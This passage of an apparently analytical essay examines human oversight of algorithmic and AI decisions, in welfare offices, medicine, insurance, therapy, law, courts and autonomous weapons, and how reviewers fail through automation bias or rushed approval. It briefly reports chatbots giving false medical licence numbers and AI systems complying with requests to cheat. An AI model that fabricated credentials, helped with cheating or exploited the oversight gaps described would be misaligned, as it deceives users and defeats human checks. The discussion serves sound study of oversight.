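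A randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county gives stronger evidence. In *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for some families, chosen at random, and were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score led them to pay more attention to things it did not cover, such as recent changes in the family.

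Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool also did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly because it was neither lawful nor practical for the county to let the algorithm decide. The estimate is therefore less certain than the fall in injuries, which the trial measured.

In both child-welfare systems, and among the best bail judges, people seem to have helped because they had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. That advantage may shrink as language models read whole case files, including call transcripts. A reviewer who gets the same file as the AI, and less time to read it, can add little beyond a second opinion. Reviewers may still learn something new if they meet the claimant or phone the family's doctor. For the same reason, a hearing is likely to improve parole decisions more than a second reading of the file.

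### Does a weak safeguard make things worse?

The American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. People can't reliably provide the oversight that the policies expect.
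3. The condition therefore makes the algorithms seem acceptable without making them safe, and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them.
4. So an agency should have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that its plan for oversight works, and the public should be able to approve or reject the plan first.

Green had some direct evidence for the second step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which seeing a risk score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

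The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when a system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she points out that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the operator. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

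Defenders of supervision can dispute Green's second step, because the child-welfare studies show that some people do catch errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine makes this reply but accepts much of the criticism. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad advice over several rounds, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It proposes that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. Green's remedy is similar, but he also wants public approval beforehand.

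Baum and colleagues respond by changing when people supervise. They concede that reviewing an AI's individual actions is a fragile safeguard, and think it becomes nearly useless when the AI takes hundreds of small steps. They propose that a person set the rules, values and limits before the AI starts, specify when it must stop and ask, and inspect its records afterwards. In a benefits office, a manager might require the AI to refer any claim involving a bereavement or missing documents to a person. This approach uses people's time well, but it depends on someone foreseeing the hard cases, and the argument from mercy starts from the fact that nobody can foresee them all. They partly allow for this by having people revise the rules after each inspection, though the revision comes too late for the first claimant with an unforeseen problem.

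Even if Green is right that reviewers usually fail, it does not follow that governments should stop using the algorithms. Someone who trusts the bail algorithm could conclude from the same evidence that judges should lose the power to override it. The better conclusion depends on how the AI performs without reviewers, and on whether the person affected has a claim to a human decision however well the AI performs. Green's third step is harder to reject. If an agency cannot show that its reviewers catch errors, it should not cite them as the reason its system is safe.

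### Signs an auditor can measure

An auditor would probably start with the override rate, which is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether the reviewers' changes were correct. The reviewers described at the start of this section change 312 decisions, or 3.1% of the total, and are wrong in 192 of those cases. Another team could change 312 decisions, be right every time, and leave only 88 errors. Both teams have the same override rate, so either both or neither would meet a legal minimum.

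Re-examining the overrides is more useful. If experienced staff decide those 312 cases again, without knowing the AI's or the first reviewer's decision, they will find about 120 good overrides and 192 bad ones. At 15 minutes per case, this takes 78 hours. It shows directly that review is adding errors, but it does not reveal the 280 errors the reviewers missed.

An auditor can measure those by planting, say, 100 wrong recommendations in the reviewers' ordinary files, using invented or closed cases so that a missed error harms nobody. If the reviewers correct 30, their true catch rate is probably between 21% and 40%, below the 48% they need. The planted cases should resemble the AI's real mistakes, because a reviewer who notices an impossible age may still miss an income figure from the wrong month. They should also be rare, or reviewers will become more alert than usual. *Data Governance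 for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in training as well.

Reviewers' confidence doesn't reliably show whether their supervision works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI that wrote computer code. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, and they ran generic checks that could not have exposed those defects.

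An office can learn more if it records the reviewer's judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, the recommendation itself and the reviewer's final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends this for clinicians, so that a hospital can count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one, as well as the reverse. The benefits clause in the previous section already requires a provisional decision, which would provide the record of the reviewer's first judgment.

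Other signs are cheaper to collect, though each can mislead:

| What to measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviewers decide faster than anyone could read the file | A reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else |
| Overrides by each reviewer | One reviewer almost never disagrees, or disagrees far more than colleagues | Some reviewers get harder cases |
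| Decisions late in the day | Agreement with the AI rises as the shift goes on | The office may leave simple cases until last |
| Work needed to override | Disagreeing takes a report, and agreeing takes a click | Some reviewers write the report anyway |
| Cases nobody reviews | A random sample contains many errors | A small sample can miss rare but serious errors |

Formal rules rarely mention the work needed to override an AI tool, so it is easy to overlook. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. The public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker has the final say, but a research participant pointed out that it could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and might have to justify any departure from the tool's advice to quality-control staff. An auditor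 can test for such pressures by timing how long it takes to accept the advice and to override it, and by checking whether reviewers who override more often get worse appraisals.

The sample of unreviewed cases matters because oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about public services.

Parole is harder to audit in this way. An auditor can plant another prisoner's offence or a wrong release date in a file to test whether board members read it. But nobody can plant a wrong judgment about remorse without first knowing the right one. To check judgments like that, an auditor would have to sit in on hearings, read the written reasons and ask whether they fit the prisoner.

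## Rules for doctors, therapists, lawyers and judges

Doctors, therapists and lawyers need a licence to practise, and judges need an appointment, so rules about who may exercise judgment in these professions predate AI. Most of these professions now let their members use AI and hold them responsible for the result. Bans are narrower and apply to specific acts, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for care, a therapeutic conversation with a client, or a court's judgment. The rules differ between professions largely because of whether someone can check the AI's work before it affects anyone, and who gains from a wrong decision.

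### Doctors

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a "physician-in-the-loop", a licensed physician who reviews all AI outputs, and has final authority over them, "before they shape clinical care". But it also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, as long as humans remain accountable. It does not list these tasks. An automated insulin pump fits this exception, but it violates the first requirement because it adjusts doses without a physician reviewing each one.

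The American Medical Association (AMA) hedges more. Under its current policy, which the physician Roxanne Tyroch reprints in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), "with few exceptions, there generally should be" a qualified human in the loop who can intervene or override the AI. Because the power to intervene is enough under this policy, that person might only be on the loop by Baum and Laux's definition. The policy is stricter about who that person is, requiring a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, so a family doctor who can't read mammograms could not supervise an AI that reads them.

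Neither text is law. The World Medical Association is a confederation of national medical associations, and AMA policy mainly determines what the AMA campaigns for. A doctor who ignores them risks a penalty only if a licensing board or a court treats them as evidence of good practice.

The World Medical Association and the American Medical Association (AMA) also differ over blame. The World Medical Association wants legal liability shared, but insists that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment always lies with the physician. The AMA wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. If a hospital requires doctors to use an AI and this stops them from preventing harm, the AMA would make the hospital liable. That position is convenient for doctors, but it also keeps them from becoming a "moral crumple zone", meaning people who take the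 blame for the failures of a system they did not choose.

Delaware's HB 191, passed in April 2026, bars any nonhuman entity, including an AI, from being licensed as a doctor, nurse or physician assistant, or from using those titles (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). The bill does not limit how far a licensed doctor may rely on an AI.

Utah, by contrast, is testing AI systems that renew certain routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. State officials waived the rules that would have prevented this, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Utah's medical board wanted the first pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). By October the experiment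 had expanded to several companies, and two health systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

A wrong renewal can hurt patients even though it gives them what they asked for, which weakens the case for one-way authority here. For example, a patient's kidneys may have worsened, making the old dose dangerous. Waiting for an appointment can also hurt someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets. Which risk is greater depends on the drug, so a list of permitted drugs makes more sense here than a general rule about prescribing.

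### Insurers who refuse to pay for care

US health insurers often require their approval before they will pay for a treatment, and they may refuse if they think it is not medically necessary. Refusing saves them money, which is a good reason to set stricter rules for them than for a doctor choosing a treatment.

Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an AI, algorithm or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is unnecessary. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would break this rule whether or not the insurer's software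 counted as AI.

The law applies to health plans, disability insurers and the contractors who review requests for them. A health plan that wilfully breaks it commits a crime, and the regulator can also impose financial penalties. Two older parts of the same statute make the rule much more useful. One gives a plan five business days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases, so it can't leave requests waiting indefinitely for a human. The other requires a plan that refuses a request to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which is close to what Baum and colleagues mean by answerability.

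The law is less clear about approvals. One paragraph lets a plan's ordinary staff approve requests, but another reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and an approval could count as one. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) avoids this problem by allowing algorithms to "process and approve" requests but not to deny care on grounds of medical necessity without human review. Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill.

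Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and more than a dozen now have them, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws look alike in summary, but small differences in wording matter. If an AI recommends refusing a scan, for example, the wording could determine whether a doctor must read the file before signing the refusal.

| Law | Rule on refusals | Doctor reads the file and agrees | Doctor signs unread |
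|---|---|---|---|
| California (2024) | A clinician must decide after considering the patient's case | Allowed | Breach |
| Nebraska (2025) | AI may not be the sole basis | Allowed | Disputed |
| Texas (2025) | No automated system may make the refusal "wholly or partly" | Probably a breach | Breach |
| Arizona (2025) | The medical director must review each case and not rely solely on anyone's recommendation | Allowed | Breach |
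| Washington (2026) | A clinician must evaluate the case, and only approvals may be automatic | Allowed | Breach |

Nebraska's rule, as summarised by the American Medical Association, has the same weakness as "solely" in European data protection law, because an insurer can argue that the signature was a second basis. The Texas Legislature closed that gap in SB 815 by defining an automated decision system to include one that merely suggests or recommends a conclusion. The act adds no new penalty, but it lets the insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's use of such systems at any time. Texas insurers may still use AI for "administrative support", and they will probably argue that this includes summarising a patient's file, even though a summary can influence the doctor who reads it.

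Arizona's legislators began with a ban on using AI to deny claims and then removed every reference to AI, according to the AMCP's *State Legislative Update* (2025). This may have made the law better, because a medical director who copies an underpaid contractor's recommendation treats the patient no better than one who copies an AI's. The final wording covers both without having to define AI.

### Therapists

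In therapy, the conversation is a large part of the treatment. A doctor can read an AI's draft prescription before the patient takes the drug, but a therapist can't approve every sentence of a live conversation between a client and a chatbot. This helps explain why several states have banned AI from therapeutic conversations but let doctors use it under supervision.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bans some uses of AI in therapy and requires supervision of others. A licensed therapist may not let an AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically, or detect emotions or mental states. An AI may write a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may also schedule appointments, handle bills and keep therapy notes. The client must give specific written consent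 before the therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session.

The act also bars companies and individuals from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine them up to $10,000 per violation.

The ban on detecting emotions has no exception for supervised use. A therapist who used software to scan session transcripts for signs of suicidal thinking would probably break the law, even if they checked every result. This is hard to defend, because a missed warning sign could be fatal and the same therapist is allowed to use an AI's treatment plan after reviewing it.

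The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. Travis Gilly points out that the act therefore covers psychiatric nurses but not psychiatrists, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He considers the exemption deliberate. Clients need much the same protection whichever of the two treats them.

Tennessee's SB 1580 is much narrower. It restricts what companies may claim about a chatbot, although some accounts describe it as a similar ban. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that it prohibits therapy chatbots, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee. The operative sentence, quoted by LexBlog, forbids developers and deployers of AI systems to "advertise or represent to the public" that a system is, or can act as, a qualified mental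 health professional. A company may still offer a chatbot that discusses depression with users, as long as it doesn't present the chatbot as a professional or a substitute for one.

The Tennessee law took effect on 1 July 2026. Breaking it counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under consumer law, and private individuals can sue. It may be unclear who is responsible when a chatbot invents its own qualifications. Pennsylvania has sued the role-playing site Character.AI over this, and a reporter found that chatbots on five other sites also gave false state medical licence numbers when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). A Tennessee court would have to decide whether a company "represents" something to the public when its software makes it up in a private conversation.

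The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) covers physicians as well as therapists and relies more on supervision. Companies may not offer mental health services unless a professional provides them, except in approved research. Professionals may use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules if they review and approve the services. A professional who engages in "prohibited use" commits unprofessional conduct and can lose their licence, and companies face action under consumer law.

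But the Vermont act should be clearer, because it could end someone's career. It never directly lists what a professional may not do, so readers have to infer it from the permission to use AI with review. It is also unclear whether reading a chatbot's conversations at the end of the week would count as reviewing the service, since the client has already received it by then.

### Lawyers

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candour to generative AI, rather than listing forbidden uses. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and check its output as carefully as the tool and the task require. They need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. They may not rely on AI alone to give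 legal advice or negotiate a claim.

The opinion interprets model rules and is not binding by itself. Each state has its own version of those rules, and a lawyer who breaks their state's rules can face anything from a reprimand to disbarment.

Courts can punish lawyers too. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, in which lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cited cases were fictitious. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings.

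Supervision is easier to defend for litigation than for most of the decisions in the earlier sections. A lawyer argues for a result but doesn't decide it, and an opponent and a judge will look for mistakes in the argument. Much legal work has no such check. For example, if an AI makes a mistake in drafting a will and the lawyer misses it, the mistake may go unnoticed until after the client dies. Some states are considering licensing rules for AI in legal services and nursing, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

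### Judges and arbitrators

Judges impose decisions on people who did not choose their judge, and the rules for judges usually require a human to make the judgment. These rules differ in how much an AI may help and in whether they would change if AI improved.

In England and Wales, the judiciary's October 2025 *Artificial Intelligence: Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It accepts AI for summaries and administrative work, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for legal research that the judge can't verify. The guidance has no penalties of its own. The main remedy for a bad judgment is an appeal, and a complaint about a judge's conduct can lead to discipline.

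The advice on legal analysis is based partly on the claim that public chatbots do not reason convincingly. That claim is already out of date for some tasks, since GPT-5 applied the law correctly in every run of Posner and Saran's experiment. The judge's personal responsibility is a better basis for a lasting rule because it does not depend on how good the AI is.

France has had a narrower but firmer rule since 1978. Under what is now Article 47 of its data protection law, when a court decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, the court may not base it on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A French judge deciding on early release therefore could not base a refusal on an automated personality profile, however well it predicted reoffending. A party can appeal a judgment that breaks the rule. The rule does not stop judges from using AI to search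 case law.

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge had exempted an autistic child from certain medical charges and had included ChatGPT's answers to legal questions in the judgment. The Court found no breach of the right to due process, because the judge had already reached a decision on other legal grounds and had not let the AI replace his reasoning. It held that AI may not replace human judgment, and it required transparency about the use of AI and checks on AI answers. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did in December 2024.

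Like the benefits clause, the Colombian test depends on a person deciding before the AI can influence them, which is difficult to prove. A judge could consult ChatGPT first and still write a judgment that puts their own reasons before ChatGPT's answers. It would be much harder to catch a judge who, unlike the one in Cartagena, wasn't open about using it.

In opinions issued in December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told all Chinese courts that AI may not replace judges in making decisions, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI outputs only as a reference, and they remain responsible for their judgments. But some Chinese courts have used software that issues a warning when a draft judgment departs from similar cases. A judge who expects to explain every warning to a superior may find it safer to follow the software, even though it is formally only an aid.

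Arbitration is different because the parties agree to it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties want settled on documents alone. The AI analyses the claims and drafts an award, then a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final version. This leaves far more of the reasoning to AI than the English guidance recommends for judges. French law is stricter and requires an arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person.

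Susienka would let people choose an AI judge, and two construction companies with lawyers seem quite capable of making that choice. The money at stake is also easier to replace than a year of someone's freedom. Consent would mean much less if a phone company required its customers to accept AI arbitration in their contracts.

### What a licence adds to a statute

Vermont's threat to professionals' licences may have more effect than Illinois's $10,000 fine. A company can treat the fine as a business expense, but a therapist who loses a licence can no longer practise. Vermont's penalty also falls on the person who decides whether to read the AI's work.

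A licensed professional also has a personal duty that an employer can't cancel. If a manager tells an insurer's doctor to sign 200 refusals in one morning, the doctor can reply that this would breach professional rules. Köbis and colleagues found that people often refused requests to cheat that AI systems complied with, and a licence gives people a further reason to refuse. This works only if the professional rules cover the job. Insurers' reviewers don't treat the patients whose requests they review. The American Medical Association's *AMA adds more to its game plan to fix prior authorization* reports that, to address this, the association's delegates declared that reviewing requests for an insurer is a medical decision.

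Professional standards of competence can also change without new legislation, unlike a statutory ban on a tool. The same duty of competence could at first require a lawyer to distrust an AI and, ten years later, make it negligent to work without one. *Formal Opinion 512* accepts that lawyers may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently.

These rules apply only to licensed professionals. A chatbot company has no such licence, so a state that relied on professional discipline alone would regulate a therapist who uses AI carefully but not a company that replaces therapists with it. Illinois and Vermont therefore regulate companies too.

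### Whose interests the rules protect

Professionals who help write these rules have an obvious interest in keeping the work for themselves. One stated aim of Illinois' law is "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120 (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024). The AMA's policy also opposes making doctors bear the costs of AI systems without sufficient payment.

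A rule can protect both professionals' incomes and their clients. SB 1120 helps treating doctors, who get paid when insurers approve care, and patients who would otherwise go without it. The AMA's June 2026 policy against autonomous AI in coverage decisions also helps both groups. In the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard warns that replacing physicians' decisions with AI would break down the relationship between patient and physician. This is a weaker argument for the policy, because an insurer's reviewer usually has no relationship with the patient.

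Illinois's law seems to protect therapists' incomes. A therapist may have an AI draft a treatment plan and charge for the session, but a company may not offer the AI's help as therapy to someone who can't afford a therapist. Income can't be the whole explanation, though, because the act exempts religious counselling and peer support, which also compete with paid therapy. Tennessee's law protects therapists' incomes much less, because it leaves the chatbots available. *Formal Opinion 512* costs lawyers money. A lawyer who charges by the hour and spends 15 minutes getting an AI to draft a document may bill only for those 15 minutes and the time spent checking the draft.

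How much harm a ban on AI therapy does depends on what people would have instead. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave some of 210 adults access to a chatbot called Therabot and put the others on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among those with the chatbot. A waiting list is the right comparison for someone who can't get a therapist, though the trial does not show that Therabot is as good as one. Researchers designed Therabot for treatment and monitored its conversations, so the result is weak evidence about companion chatbots that invent medical licences. A state could reasonably license tested products and ban the rest, and Vermont's exception for research at least allows the testing.

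### Lost skills

Professional rules assume that a human can notice when the AI is wrong. The AMA's definition of a qualified human requires a doctor who could do the work alone, but using AI every day might weaken that ability.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

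A fall of six percentage points in three months is worrying, but lost skill may not explain all of it. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the doctors' workload may have changed. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. If lost skill were the only change, the AI would probably have made up for more of it, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

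If the effect is real, it weakens supervision more than it weakens the case for using AI. A hospital where doctors with AI find more cancers than doctors ever did alone is better off on ordinary days, but worse off when the system fails or when it needs a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. The problem could be greater for people who train with AI from the start, because they may never acquire the skill that the Polish doctors started with.

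The World Medical Association asks health organisations to provide simulation exercises, regular practice and documented plans for working without AI. A hospital could go further and have each doctor do, say, one colonoscopy in ten with the AI off, then compare detection rates every few months. Doctors might miss growths in those examinations that the AI would have shown, so the hospital should switch it on for a second look before each one ends.

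## Lethal force: the hardest test of ban against supervision

An army that kills the wrong person can't correct its mistake, whereas a parole board that wrongly refuses release can hold another hearing. The person killed had no hearing, received no reasons and never agreed to let a machine decide. Supporters of a ban therefore have their strongest case in war. Their opponents do too, because an army that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose soldiers, or the war, to an enemy that doesn't wait, and no court can reliably make both sides obey the same rule.

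### From detection to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after someone has activated them. An attack runs roughly as follows:

1. A person decides to attack and activates the weapon.
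2. Its sensors detect something, such as heat, movement or a radar signal.
3. The weapon compares this with a target profile, such as the shape and speed of a type of tank.
4. If they match, the weapon selects the object as its target.
5. The weapon strikes, unless someone calls it off.

The person who activates the weapon knows what kind of thing it will hit, but not which one, or exactly when and where. A landmine fits the definition without any AI, because a footstep sets it off. A drone that flies itself but fires only at targets a pilot picks does not fit, and neither does software that recommends targets to an officer.

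The main proposals involve a person at different steps in the use of lethal force. The table includes the US military's policy (Directive 3000.09) and the terms the AI company Anthropic sought from the Pentagon.

| Proposal | Where it puts a person | May the weapon select its own target? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, weapons aimed at people | At the selection of each target | No |
| ICRC, weapons aimed at objects | At activation, within strict limits, and then as a supervisor where feasible | Yes |
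| Directive 3000.09 | Wherever "appropriate" | Yes |
| Anthropic's terms | Somewhere between its model and the strike | Not using Anthropic's model |

Pope Leo XIV's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines also seems to require a person to select the target, although his encyclical does not divide an attack into steps.

### What the Red Cross would ban

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning two kinds of autonomous weapons and restricting all others. One kind is weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If a weapon keeps learning after launch, for example, its commander can't know what it will come to treat as a target.

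This ban on unpredictable weapons could cover more systems than it first appears to, because the ICRC lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. An army might train a system on pictures of tanks, stop it from learning any more, and test it thoroughly. Nobody could fully explain each of its choices, but testers could measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. The drafters of a treaty would need to decide whether a measured error rate counts as "sufficient" prediction, and under what battlefield conditions.

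The other ban covers weapons that target people. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands gains legal protection within seconds, and a weapon working from a general profile may not detect the surrender. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* lists three parts of this objection: loss of human agency, loss of human dignity and erosion of moral responsibility. These are close to the arguments from respect and from the responsibility gap.

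This ban is modeled on the one on landmines. In 1997 most states banned mines set off by a person, but not those set off by a vehicle. The same distinction would let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank and kill the four soldiers inside, but not attack the same soldiers on foot. The legal reason for the ban can justify that difference, since a tank is easier to identify than a fighter and its crew's surrender is less likely to go unnoticed. But the ethical reason can't justify it, because if a machine's decision to kill denies a soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why sitting in a tank should change that.

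For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would limit the duration, area and number of strikes, and keep the weapons away from civilians. The weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. A farmhouse becomes a military target when soldiers fire from it and may stop being one when they leave, a change that is difficult to capture in a target profile. As far as feasible, people would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

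Apart from mines, most autonomous weapons in use already come close to meeting these limits, according to the ICRC. Militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships where no civilians are present, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. But armies are now investing in swarms and in loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target.

### The American standard

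The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The weapons must also perform reliably under realistic conditions, and some need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it does not cover mines.

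When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, it kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had been central to the US position in talks at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive resolves the phrase's ambiguity and that the directive allows the United States to keep developing autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the new text did not explain "appropriate levels".

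Some flexibility is reasonable, because a gun that shoots down missiles needs less human judgment per shot than an air strike on a house. But the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons, and an outsider can't easily show that it has decided wrongly.

The directive is also a policy, not a statute, so the executive can change it without Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favoured a more limited update. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the rewrite was due by early September. It is unclear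 whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 wording may be out of date.

### Speed and incoming missiles

A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds. If ten arrive together, a sailor who had to approve each shot would have less than a second per missile. Ships therefore carry guns that can detect and fire at missiles by themselves while a sailor watches and can stop the firing.

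This objection is decisive against a rule that a person must approve every shot, but it barely weakens the Red Cross position, which allows autonomous weapons to attack missiles. Destroying a missile also isn't a morally sensitive decision, since it requires no judgment about what any person deserves or needs.

Missile defence becomes a morally sensitive decision when the target turns out to be an aircraft. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had little time to question it. Automation bias is hard to resist when hesitating could mean being killed, so a person with a few seconds to intervene may add very little protection. Keeping friendly aircraft out of the area, or making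 sure they identify themselves, would probably protect them better.

Some people apply the argument from speed to attacks as well. If an enemy jams the link between a drone and its pilot, a drone that can choose its own target can still finish the mission. An army whose drones need permission to attack may also lose to one whose drones don't. Each side therefore has a reason to remove people from its decisions, even if both would be safer keeping them involved. The ICRC warns of unforeseen interactions between opposing systems, which could escalate a conflict before anyone understood what had started it. Speed therefore gives states reason to want shared limits, but also to fear that an enemy will break them.

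### Compliance with the laws of war

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to look for tanks over ten square kilometres for six hours. The ICRC holds that the commander must judge at launch whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. If refugees walk past a tank in the fifth hour, that judgment may be out of date. The commander could assess a ten-minute search of an empty valley much more easily.

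The roboticist Ronald Arkin took the opposite view in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because a robot doesn't have to protect its own life. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, but an army could program a robot to wait, even at the risk of losing the robot. This is plausible, and soldiers do commit crimes out of fear and revenge, which robots don't feel. But armies rarely publish the records needed to compare the two fairly.

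The ICRC reads the law as placing these duties on people, who cannot delegate them to a machine, so a more accurate robot would not fully resolve its objection. But the ICRC also says that a human always makes the decision to launch. An autonomous weapon is therefore compatible with the law if the person who launches it can foresee its effects well enough. This supports tight limits on time, area and targets more clearly than it supports a complete ban.

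### Verification

A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a few lines of software, which an army could change after inspectors leave. Records of who approved each strike would help, but few armies would show them to an enemy, and an army could forge them.

Supporters of a ban can reply that imperfect treaties still save lives. The ICRC credits the landmine treaty with a vast decrease in victims, although some military powers have not given up the weapon. It also cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before anyone had used the lasers on the battlefield. But the ICRC explains that full compliance with that ban was possible only because armies had not yet fielded the weapons. Autonomous weapons are already in use, so the precedent is weaker here.

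A duty of supervision is even harder to verify because, as in a benefits office, inspectors would also have to find out whether the person who approved each strike had considered the evidence.

### Seconds per target

The best-known evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* that the Israeli military had used an AI system of that name to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and officers said they mostly checked that the target was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

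The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. Time-stamped approval records could settle much of this disagreement, but the public has not seen any.

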